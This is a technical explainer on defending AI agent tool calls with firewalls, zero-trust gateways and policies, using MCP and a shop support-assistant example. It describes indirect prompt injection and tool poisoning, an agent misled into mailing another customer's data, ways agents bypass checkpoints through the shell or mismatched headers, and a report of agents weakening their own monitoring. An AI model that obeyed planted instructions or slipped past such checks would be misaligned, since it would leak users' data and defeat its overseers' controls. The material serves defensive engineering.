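# Zero-trust and web-application-firewall defences for AI agent tool calls: what they catch and what they miss

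## What passes between an agent and its tools, and what a filter can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to do things like search a database, read and send mail, edit files or call web services. A tool call is the agent's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Since a bad call can leak data or move money, many organisations put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, which is any component that intercepts their messages and can allow, change or block them. Most checkpoints borrow from two older security practices. A web application firewall inspects requests for signs of attack, and a zero-trust design checks who is making each request. Engineers developed both for ordinary software, whose requests follow from its code. Much of the difficulty in applying them to agents arises because an agent's requests depend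 on whatever text its model has just read.

### The agent loop and its messages

Suppose an online shop's support assistant has three tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's complaint, `query_orders` looks up orders in the shop's database, and `send_email` sends mail. An employee asks it to summarise a ticket and reply to the customer.

The model has no direct connection to any of these systems. A surrounding program, the client, gives the model a context, which holds the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a proposed call. The client sends the call to the tool server, the program that offers and runs the tools, and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and proposes its next call, and the process repeats until the model writes a final answer. This small job takes at least three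 rounds, one each for the ticket, the orders and the email.

Many agents call their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol built on JSON-RPC, a text format for sending another program a request to run something. MCP's main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July announcement of the protocol's current revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

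A checkpoint on an MCP connection handles three kinds of message: the tool list, the call and the result. The client first asks the server what tools it has. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. The client normally puts the description in front of the model, so the model is reading prose written by whoever runs the server. When the model has chosen a tool, the client sends the call:

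```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "query_orders",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-1042"}}}
```

The server runs the query and returns the result:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Order 5531: kettle, delivered 3 Nov"}],
            "isError": false}}
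```

A real request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version and the client software's name and capabilities. Since July 2026, the HTTP headers have also included the method and tool name, so a firewall can read them without parsing the message body. None of these fields records why the model made the call. They also don't include the employee's original request to the client, so a checkpoint between client and server doesn't receive it unless someone arranges to send it separately.

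The current revision also has no sessions, so nothing in the protocol itself links the email the assistant sends to the ticket it read a moment earlier. A checkpoint can connect the two only if its builder has it store earlier messages and work out which ones belong to the same task.

### What a web application firewall checks

A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter that inspects web requests for known attack patterns or departures from an expected format. An MCP call sent over HTTP is a web request with a JSON body, so a WAF can inspect it before it reaches the tool server.

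The more familiar method is to match calls against known-bad patterns. *MCP Guardian* (Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a checkpoint built for MCP that compares the arguments of every call with a short list of text patterns, covering fragments typical of database attacks, destructive shell commands and references to sensitive files. It blocks or flags any call that matches. This method only catches patterns that somebody thought of beforehand, so an attacker can look for a wording that the list lacks.

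The alternative is to define the known-good form and refuse everything else. MCP makes this easier because each tool already comes with an input schema. If the shop's schema for `query_orders` requires the letter C, a hyphen and four digits, no database command fits, including commands that nobody has invented yet. But a known-good rule can only be as strict as the field allows. The example weather tool in the MCP specification takes a location of type "string", which allows any text. A builder could tighten that rule, but can do little to restrict the body of an email, which can legitimately contain almost any text.

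What a filter can catch also depends on which direction of traffic it scans. Kumar and colleagues' checkpoint scans the arguments sent to the tool, but only logs the tool's response before passing it to the model.

### What zero trust adds

A WAF rule checks the content of a request regardless of who sent it, whereas zero trust is about the sender. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-207), describes zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request, on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. Least privilege means that a caller gets only the access its task needs. A request gets no extra trust for coming from inside the company network.

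Zero-trust systems divide the work between two components. The policy decision point decides whether a caller may access a resource, based on the caller's identity, the organisation's rules and circumstances such as the time or the caller's recent behaviour. The policy enforcement point sits in the traffic and opens or closes the connection accordingly. For tool calls, the enforcement point is usually a gateway, a separate network service in front of many tool servers. The decision point is whatever service decides whether, for example, the support assistant may call `query_orders`.

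Zero trust does not fully settle how often access must be checked. Rose and colleagues define it in terms of per-request decisions, but one of their tenets grants access per session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". For tool calls, the per-request requirement is the more natural reading because MCP no longer has sessions.

All of this depends on identifying the caller, and the checkpoint often has little information about who that is. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents on the company's own platform that log in with a fixed identifier and secret. Their calls to tools carry no user identity, and some tools accept a shared key with broad access. In such a deployment, the decision point can identify the support assistant making a call but not the employee it is acting for.

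Even perfect identification has a limit. Rose and colleagues note that an attacker with the credentials and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to read the employee database, because that employee is allowed to read it. They also warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. They meant agents that help administer the security system itself, but the description fits a support assistant reasonably well.

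### Instructions that arrive as data

Attackers usually trick an agent through indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker needs no account and no access to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat and on their own test applications. Those models have long been superseded, but the cause that Greshake and colleagues identified, a blurred line between data and instructions, remains.

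A useful comparison is SQL injection, the classic database attack in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries cure it by having the programmer send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot treat the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why language models have no such cure. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and information. Developers can train a model to respect such a division, or mark the untrusted passages, and both make the attack harder, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

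For the same reason, David C is wary of filters that block known-bad phrases in what a model reads. The list of dangerous database constructions is long, but it has some structure because a database accepts a fixed grammar. A model accepts any phrasing in any language, so an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

The planted text can also sit in the tool list. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description. Invariant Labs demonstrated it on the coding agent Cursor and gave it that name in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The model reads the full description, while users typically see a simplified version. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) observe in *MCP-DPT* that conventional software interfaces are usually static and checked by machine, whereas MCP puts natural-language text where it can steer the agent before any tool has run. A poisoned tool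 may therefore cause harm even if the agent never calls it.

An agent can become what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it for them. In ordinary software this is a bug that programmers can fix. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends planning for the damage a misled model could do with its tools.

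### Three failures of the support assistant

Return to the assistant with its ticket. Suppose that three different things go wrong on three different days.

(a) A customer has typed a database attack string where the order number should be, and the model copies it unchanged into the argument of `query_orders`.

(b) The tool server also offers `issue_refund`, which belongs to the billing team's agent. The support assistant, trying to be helpful, calls it.

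(c) The ticket contains text that in effect gives the model instructions. The assistant follows them, looking up another customer's order history and mailing it to an address given in the ticket. Both calls are well formed, and the assistant's role allows it to use both tools.

| | Bytes of the call | Caller's identity | Purpose | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Attack string | Abnormal: database commands in place of an order number | Support assistant, within its role | Makes no difference | The argument itself |
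| (b) Refund | Normal | Support assistant, outside its role | Makes no difference | The tool name together with the caller's role |
| (c) Misdirected email | Normal | Support assistant, within its role | The attacker's, and no field records it | Nothing in the call taken alone |

WAFs are designed to catch attack strings like this one. A known-bad pattern will probably match it, and a strict schema will certainly reject it if it does not fit the required format. The filter does not need to know the purpose of the call, because no legitimate task requires database commands in an order number. Even if the filter fails, a tool server that uses parameterised queries is safe from this attack, so the WAF is a second line of defence here.

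A WAF can't tell from the contents of the refund request that it should be blocked, because the same request would be legitimate if it came from the billing agent. Zero trust can easily block it, provided that the agents have separate identities and someone has specified which tools each agent may call. The rule should apply even if the customer is owed the money.

The email is much harder for a filter to judge. Its body holds order data, but sending order data to customers is part of the assistant's job. The recipient's address is unfamiliar, but so is every new customer's. The caller is the real assistant using its own credentials. The employee could have asked the assistant to send the same order history to the same address because the other customer's accountant needed it, and a filter that reads only the call would have to treat both cases alike.

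This pattern also appears outside toy examples. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance agent in which a silently altered tool description led the agent to attach a summary of unpaid invoices to a routine supplier check. The tool was approved, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went to a server on the allowed list. Microsoft's incident responders judged each action legitimate on its own and warned that default settings might raise no alert.

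A checkpoint can still help against (c), but it needs more information than the call contains. The planted text passed through the checkpoint in the result of `read_ticket`, where a filter could have examined it. A checkpoint that had kept the ticket could detect that the order history belongs to somebody else. Restricting `query_orders` to the customer on the open ticket would make (c) much more like (b). The purpose of a call is still hard to determine. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked outside experts how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how zero trust applies to agents. A checkpoint could ask the model for its reason, but if the model has been misled, that reason may well be unreliable.

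### How to measure a defence

Two of the usual measures describe the filter. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate items it blocks. They correspond to the false negatives and false positives of ordinary security monitoring. The other two describe the whole agent with its defences switched on. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

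The two pairs are easy to confuse, and their numbers can differ a lot. If a filter misses 10% of planted texts and the model follows the instructions in 30% of those that reach it, the attack success rate is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. A model that follows planted instructions more often would raise that rate, even with the same filter. The 3% is also per attempt, so if attempts are independent, someone who can file a hundred tickets has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

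False blocks accumulate in a similar way. With a false-block rate of 1% per call, and again assuming independence, about 18% of twenty-call tasks run into at least one false block. How far benign utility falls depends on whether the agent can find another way to finish.

All four figures also depend on what is in the test set. A WAF tested only on attack strings like the one in (a) could have a measured miss rate close to zero and still let through every email like the one in (c).

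## Placing the checkpoint so that every call passes through it

A checkpoint can only stop the calls that reach it. The shop's support assistant has a few tools on a single server, so one checkpoint in front of that server covers everything the assistant can do. A coding agent that can run shell commands is harder to cover because it can often reach the same file or website in several ways, many of which involve no MCP message.

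### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the classical test for a component of this kind. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might be hostile and able to write programs of their own. Anderson's answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of permitted uses. The mechanism must meet three requirements:

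- It must always be invoked, so that no access goes round it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. Under a Honeywell operating system of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. That made the operating system part of the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

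Anderson was more hopeful about a system that only answered database queries, as long as its users could not write programs. The support assistant is close to that case, but a coding agent with a shell is much closer to the general programming that Anderson considered so hard to secure.

The requirements don't cover whether a permitted action is wise. A checkpoint could meet all three and still pass the misdirected email in (c).

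### Four placements and the calls that go round them

| Placement | What it can read | What encryption hides | What goes round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent program | The user's request, the model's context and each proposed call | Nothing, because the hook runs before the client encrypts the call | Whatever a permitted shell command does once it is running; tools that the model provider runs |
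| Local wrapper around a tool server | Messages to and from that server | Nothing on the local connection | Other servers, shell commands, direct web requests, provider-run tools |
| Network gateway | Messages to and from every server behind it | Nothing, if the encrypted connection ends at the gateway | Local servers, shell commands, provider-run tools, and direct web requests unless the network blocks them |
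| Passive network sensor | Copies of the traffic on its part of the network | Nearly everything except addresses, sizes, timing and the opening handshake | The same routes as for a gateway, except direct web requests that cross its part of the network |

A hook is code that the agent program runs just before each tool call. It has the most information of the four, including the employee's original request, which a checkpoint further along normally lacks. Its weakness is incomplete coverage. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that the access checks sat in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write went through the shell. The study tested whether the boundary holds, so it doesn't report how often an attacker would succeed in crossing it.

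A developer can put the hook at the single point where the agent framework invokes tools. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) does this and adds a program that scans the source code for calls that skip the hook. The scan can't follow calls whose target is determined only at run time, or look inside third-party libraries, so the paper claims only to make accidental bypass harder.

The agent may also be able to tamper with the checkpoint, because it usually runs with all of its user's permissions. If the user can edit the file that holds the hook's settings, an agent with a shell probably can too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A rule in the agent's prompt is even weaker protection, and Li and colleagues conclude that it meets none of Anderson's requirements.

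A local wrapper suits tool servers that run on the user's machine. The client typically starts such a server as a program and exchanges messages with it directly, so nothing crosses the network. The client can instead start a wrapper, which starts the server and relays the messages. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between a client and a tool server that is meant to satisfy all three requirements. The proxy runs as a separate process, the agent cannot change its rules, and developers can test each layer of rules separately. But the claim that the proxy is always invoked rests on the assumption that the deployment gives the agent no other path to the tools.

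A gateway covers many servers at once. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, puts one between the agents and all their tool servers, and optionally another in front of the model. The gateway is a natural place to apply access rules. It can read everything it relays, since the client's encrypted connection ends there. However, a client uses the gateway only if it is configured to, and a script the agent writes can ignore that configuration.

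Network rules can close this gap for traffic that leaves the machine. *Stop Means Stop* tested a tool in an isolated network space with no outside connection of its own. The tool could not connect directly to the outside, but it could still connect through the checkpoint. This isolation makes the checkpoint much harder to avoid, but it doesn't stop local actions such as deleting a file, which need no network.

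Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own machines, so those calls may never cross the customer's network. The customer may find a record of them in the model's reply, but only after the calls have happened. In practice, the customer can either accept the provider's controls or switch those tools off.

A builder can catch shell commands at the operating system, below the agent. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests any program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. It can block one operation inside a running command and let the rest continue. A network proxy handles web requests. A fixed profile decides the clear cases, and a language model judges the others by whether the operation is necessary and safe for the task. This covers far more than a hook does, but nobody can test a language model completely in Anderson's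 sense.

*Kairos* (2026) also places its monitor on the host, where it mediates what goes out and tracks what comes in. The monitor can hold a proposed action and check it later, and it tells the agent if it refuses the action. A monitor that can only release or refuse must decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, often without knowing enough about where the instruction came from.

Even a check in the operating system's kernel may have gaps. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a kernel-level gateway, claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths. Its author later withdrew the claim and disclosed six paths that the gateway did not yet check. Builders can roughly test their own coverage by listing the routes from an agent to a resource and trying a harmless call on each.

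### What the July 2026 headers let a firewall do

The method and tool name have been in the HTTP headers since the revision of 28 July 2026. *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the proposal behind the change, explains that WAFs and rate limiters could not apply rules based on these fields while they were only in the JSON body. An ordinary order lookup now carries these headers, among others:

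```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: query_orders
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the specification page for MCP over HTTP, requires every request to carry `Mcp-Method`. Requests to call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt must also carry `Mcp-Name`.

The same revision made the protocol stateless by removing the opening handshake and sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, any copy of a server can now handle any request. A firewall can likewise apply a simple rule without a record of how the connection began. For failure (b), the rule is to refuse any support assistant request in which `Mcp-Name` is `issue_refund`.

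A tool server can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. The specification's example is a database tool whose `region` argument is copied into the `Mcp-Param-Region` header. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests using such headers to route and limit calls by region, tenant (the customer organisation whose data is involved), environment or priority. These headers should not contain secrets, because every load balancer and logging system on the way can read their values.

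Even with these headers, a filter looking for the attack string in (a) must parse the body, because unmarked arguments appear only there. Tool results have no matching headers to summarise their content. A server may return a result as one JSON object or as a stream of events, and a checkpoint that scans results must handle both.

If a tool name contains characters that a header can't safely hold, the client sends it in Base64, which represents arbitrary data as plain text. A filter has to decode the name before comparing it with its rules. Without this step, a list of permitted tools will only block some legitimate calls, but a list of forbidden tools may let a forbidden call through.

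### When the header and the body disagree

Suppose that a request arrives with `query_orders` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body:

1. The firewall reads the header, finds a tool that the support assistant may use, and forwards the request.
2. The tool server ignores the header, reads the body and issues the refund.

The firewall applied its rule correctly and the server carried out the request, but the rule had no effect. The Model Context Protocol proposal lists related dangers. A malicious client could misstate the region to send a request to a less secure one, or misstate the tenant to escape a rate limit.

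A misled model can't normally cause such a mismatch just by choosing the wrong tool, because the client fills in both places from the same proposed call. The mismatch requires a faulty or malicious client, or an agent that can write its own web requests, which is another risk of giving an agent a shell.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that processes the request body must reject the request if a header value doesn't match the corresponding value in the body, or if a required header is missing. In both cases it returns HTTP status 400 and the error code -32020. The proposal originally used -32001, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog records the change, so alerts written for the old code need updating.

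A firewall that reads only headers therefore depends on the server to do the comparison, which older servers aren't required to do. Under the specification, any intermediary that enforces rules on these headers should check `MCP-Protocol-Version` and refuse requests with an older version or none. This advice will matter for some time, because developers using the official TypeScript developer kit have to opt in to the new revision explicitly, according to Model Context Protocol's guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

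The version check also has a weakness, because the client writes that header too. A current server must refuse a version that it doesn't support, but a server built before June 2025, when the protocol had no version header, may ignore it. The builder can send each server a harmless mismatched request and see whether the server refuses it. Otherwise, the gateway can take the tool name from the body, which is safer but requires the parsing that the headers were meant to avoid.

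A header may match the body and still contain a value that nobody should trust. The release announcement says that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the proposal forbids treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. Once the server enforces matching, a gateway can rely on the header to refuse a forbidden tool. Before opening a tenant's records, however, the system must check the tenant named in the header against the authenticated user's permissions.

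### What a passive sensor can detect

Many companies already have intrusion-detection sensors on their networks. A passive sensor can't be a checkpoint for agent traffic in the sense used here, because it receives copies of messages and can't block the originals, though it might still raise an alarm.

Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, tested how two common detection tools respond to MCP traffic. A traffic generator imitated eleven profiles, including human browsing, ordinary automation, malware contacting its controller and several kinds of MCP agent. Sohail ran each profile five times, for 60 seconds each time, under each of three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by an inspecting proxy, and never encrypted.

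The first tool, Suricata, matched the traffic against 44,236 rules from a widely used public set and produced no actionable alerts on any MCP profile. Its only alerts averaged 0.25 per run for two unencrypted profiles and occurred because the traffic generator had left out a header.

This result is useful but narrow, because the MCP traffic was synthetic and legitimate. The rules were therefore correct to raise no alerts, and the study did not measure how often they miss attacks. It does show that the standard rules raised no alerts for MCP calls even when decryption exposed the method names and arguments. Sohail reasonably concludes that defenders need rules written for MCP.

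The second tool, RITA, looks for machines that contact each other at suspiciously regular intervals, as malware often does. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored every profile 0.0, even the two malware profiles included as controls, which should have scored high. RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few connections to calculate a score, and the 60-second malware runs produced fewer than 12 connection records each.

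Sohail still treats the zero scores for MCP traffic as a real detection gap, arguing that the pauses while a model reasons make the timing irregular. But one MCP profile called its tools at a steady machine pace and also scored 0.0. Without a control that RITA could detect, this half of the study shows little about whether RITA would detect an agent, though longer runs might settle that.

### Coverage on paper

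Builders who want to compare products by placement can start with the table in *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh and colleagues), which lists 49 attacks on MCP systems and marks which of 13 defences cover each. A defence gets a mark if it is in a position to detect, block or limit the attack, even if no one has measured it doing so.

The marks are concentrated on attacks involving the tools themselves, with 11 of the 13 defences marked for tool poisoning. None is marked for control-flow hijacking, in which planted text diverts the agent's sequence of calls, and apparently none is marked for goal hijacking, in which the attacker changes what the agent takes its whole task to be. Failure (c) is of this general kind.

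Transport attacks, which target the connection between client and server, also have little coverage. The table lists four such attacks. A gateway product from Lasso Security is marked as covering three of them, including interception of messages between client and server. One other product is marked as covering only collusion between agents, and no product is marked as covering poisoned messages between agents.

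The exact shares are less reliable than the pattern. In the paper's summary table, the Lasso gateway covers half of the transport attacks, but in the detailed table it covers three out of four. Every other product is at zero in the text, but two of them are at 25% in the summary table. The broader conclusion Rostamzadeh and colleagues draw still seems sound. They conclude that developers often put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, which may not be where those defences have enough information and authority to stop the attack.

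### The gateway as a target

A gateway concentrates risk as well as control. It may hold credentials for many tool servers, and some gateways also start those servers, which requires extensive permissions on the machine. An attacker who takes over the gateway may gain all of these credentials and permissions.

Docker's MCP Gateway, which runs tool servers in containers that are supposed to isolate them from the rest of the machine, had a flaw of this kind. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), a malicious label on a container image could add options to the command the gateway used to start the container. Whoever controlled the image could then reach the machine's files and run code on it with full administrator rights. The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2, and GitLab rates its severity 8.6 out of 10.

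The attack required a victim to use the malicious image, directly or through a catalogue that included it. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists 20 May as the date of the report to Docker and 24 June as the date of the coordinated release. According to the copy of Docker's advisory circulated by CERT-RENATER, the fix makes the gateway accept only descriptive fields from the label, which can no longer set options for running the container.

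The gateway itself took text from a tool's publisher and treated part of it as instructions to the operating system. This did not involve prompt injection or require a model to misread anything. Anderson's demand for a small mechanism is relevant here because each extra gateway function, such as reading image labels or launching containers, adds code that can contain a similar flaw.

An earlier flaw in the same product let an attacker operate the tools on the servers behind the gateway. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes a DNS rebinding attack, in which a malicious website tricks the visitor's browser into sending requests to a service on the visitor's own machine or network. Only the gateway's network modes were vulnerable, and Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.28.0. MCP's current HTTP rules require servers to check which website a browser request comes from and refuse it if the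 origin is invalid. A builder should confirm that the gateway does this too.

Stored credentials also need protection. Zero Day Initiative (2026) reports that the MCP server configuration in Docker Desktop kept sensitive information in plain text, where an attacker who could already run code on the machine might read it. Docker said this affected only a beta version.

A gateway can also do harm without being compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* describes an attack on Docker's AI assistant that again began with a malicious image label. This time the assistant treated the label as an instruction and passed it to the MCP gateway, which carried it out. The call went through the gateway as intended, but nothing there stopped it.

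## Deciding which agent may call which tool

A checkpoint that receives every call still has to decide which ones to allow. That depends on who is calling, and an agent's call involves both the agent and the person it is working for. Many deployments, including the Red Hat platform described earlier, can identify only the agent.

### One authorised call, step by step

Suppose that an employee asks the support assistant to deal with a ticket, and the assistant proposes a call to `query_orders`. A well-built system handles the call in five steps:

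1. The assistant proves its identity with a key or certificate that no other agent shares.
2. An authorisation server (the company's login service) issues a short-lived token, which is a signed statement that this assistant may use this one tool server for this employee.
3. The gateway checks the token's signature, its expiry time and the server it names.
4. The gateway sends the details of the call to the policy decision point, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person to approve it.
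5. The decision point records the outcome, and the gateway forwards the call if the answer was yes.

The decision point needs details of the caller and the call, as well as the agent's name. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), it receives the caller's organisation, role and identity, the tool and its arguments, any destination, and a few counts of recent calls. It reports pass, fail or not applicable for every rule. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes the matching log entry, which holds the call's input, the result of each rule, the policy version and a unique identifier. An investigator can use this entry to find out why the system allowed a particular lookup, even if the policy has since changed.

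*Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds two requirements. The same inputs must always lead to the same decision, which rules out using a language model to make it. The call must be denied if the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policy and the keys on a different machine from the agent, so that a misled agent can't rewrite its own rules.

The check also has to run again for every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example similar to the online shop. A company's agent handles support tickets and relies on permissions it stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time, and from there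 reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Acting on behalf of a user

Forwarding an employee's own login token to a tool server is the easiest way to show which employee the assistant is working for, but it is unsafe. The token may also open the employee's mail, files and other systems, so anyone who controls the tool server could use it there. The server also can't distinguish the assistant from the employee, so it can't apply stricter rules to the assistant, and its logs record the assistant's actions as the employee's.

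Token exchange avoids this. It is an extension (RFC 8693) of OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP uses. The client sends the authorisation server the employee's token along with proof of the assistant's identity, and asks for a new token for one particular server. If the assistant may act for this employee, the authorisation server issues a token with contents like these:

```json
{"sub": "employee-118",
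 "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
 "aud": "shop-tool-server",
 "scope": "read_ticket query_orders send_email",
 "iat": 1796428800, "exp": 1796429100}
```

The `sub` field names the employee, and `act` names the assistant acting for the employee. The `aud` (audience) field names the only server that should accept the token. This token expires 300 seconds after issue. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends such "on behalf of" tokens because they preserve both identities, according to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*.

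The audience field only helps if the server checks it. The current protocol requires clients to name the target server when they request a token, and requires servers to check that a token was issued for them (Model Context Protocol (2026)). WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says many builders still leave out both steps. Authorisation in MCP is optional, so a server can follow the protocol without checking tokens.

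A thief who steals the token above can use it, because tokens of this common type work for whoever holds them. But it works only at one server, for three tools, and for at most five minutes. Builders have to set these limits themselves. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), written before the July revision, says that the protocol doesn't require tokens to expire and leaves refresh and revocation to the implementer. An agent that works for hours will need to renew its token. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July revision clarifies how agents do this and how they request extra permissions partway through a task.

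A token for the right server may still grant too much access. The NSA describes how users of the GitHub tool server gave it blanket access to their code repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

### Rules from coarse to precise

| Rule | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The support assistant may call `read_ticket`, `query_orders` and `send_email` | Any arguments, including another customer's number |
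| Read-only role | A reporting assistant can read the orders database but can't change it | Reading, and perhaps leaking, every order |
| Argument limit | `query_orders` works only for the customer on the open ticket | Any number of permitted calls |
| Limit with memory | At most ten calls a minute | Slow misuse that stays under the limit |

An allowlist is the simplest rule to enforce, since the gateway only has to check the tool's name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends listing approved versions too, because a tool can change while its name stays the same.

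The same guidance shows why write access should have its own rule. Its hypothetical update agent can write anywhere in the file system so that it can install patches. When an insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. For a database, the safest way to keep an agent read-only is to give it an account that can't write, because writes will then fail even if a tool is wrongly labelled as read-only.

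Some limits depend on earlier calls, so the checkpoint has to keep a count. The example policy in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* allows three calls a minute and treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop. The loop rule catches an agent that keeps repeating the same call, but not one that changes an argument each time. The rate limit slows a runaway agent but still allows 4,320 calls a day. MCP Guardian, described earlier, also checks tokens and call rates.

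The checkpoint in *aiAuthZ* counts allowed calls to each tool in fixed periods. With a limit of three a minute, an agent could make three calls at the end of one minute and three more at the start of the next. Refused calls don't count, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with requests that were bound to fail. But an agent can also keep retrying a refused call without ever reaching the limit, so a builder should cap refusals separately.

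Spending rules should limit the running total as well as each payment. If the billing agent may refund up to £50 without approval, a hundred refunds of £49 each satisfy the rule and cost the shop £4,900. The total should cover all customers, or an attacker can stay under the limit by spreading the refunds across accounts.

A gateway that looks up the agent in a central registry on each call can revoke its access immediately. A server that checks only the token's signature and dates will keep accepting the token until it expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

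### A policy for the support assistant

Cedar is an open-source policy language developed at Amazon. Its rules state which principal (here the agent) may perform which action (the tool call) on which resource (the tool server), and under what conditions. A policy for the support assistant could look like this:

```cedar
// Read tickets and send mail
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-assistant",
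  action in [Action::"read_ticket", Action::"send_email"],
  resource == ToolServer::"shop"
) when {
  context.user_role == "support" &&
  context.calls_last_minute < 10
};

// Look up orders, but only for the customer on the open ticket
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-assistant",
  action == Action::"query_orders",
  resource == ToolServer::"shop"
) when {
  context.user_role == "support" &&
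  context.calls_last_minute < 10 &&
  context.customer_id == context.ticket_customer_id
};
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. The refund in failure (b) is therefore blocked even though the policy never mentions `issue_refund`.

Both rules check the employee's role as well as the agent's identity, so someone in marketing can't access customer orders through the support assistant. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies the same principle more widely. A call goes through only if the user's role, the agent's allowlist, the data rules, the remaining budget, any required approval and several other conditions all permit it.

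The last condition in the policy stops failure (c) as first described, because the orders requested in the planted text belong to another customer. It would also block the employee's legitimate request to send that order history to the customer's accountant, unless the employee first opened a ticket for that customer.

Cedar does not keep state between requests, so the gateway must count the calls and pass in the total. The gateway must also take `ticket_customer_id` from the ticketing system, because if the model supplied it, planted text could get the model to supply a matching value.

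Cedar also skips any rule it can't evaluate. If `ticket_customer_id` is missing, the second rule above doesn't apply and Cedar refuses the call. If a builder instead wrote a broad permission plus a `forbid` rule for mismatched customers, the missing value would disable the `forbid` rule and Cedar would allow the call.

### Policies written by a model

An organisation with hundreds of tools may want a model to draft its permission rules. For *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini to generate permission lists for 296 popular MCP servers from the servers' source code and documentation. The lists resemble Android app permissions and cover actions such as reading files, running commands and using the network. AgentBound then runs each server in a container that blocks anything its list doesn't permit. This limits what a tool server can do to the machine,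 but a builder still needs other rules for which agent may call it.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from asking the servers' developers to review 96 of the lists. About three-quarters never replied, and the figure appears to rest on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. The researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers. The generated and hand-written versions agreed on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. This figure is inflated because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions, and both versions correctly leave out the rest. Only 28 of the 48 generated lists matched the hand-written ones exactly, so a person should review each list before using it.

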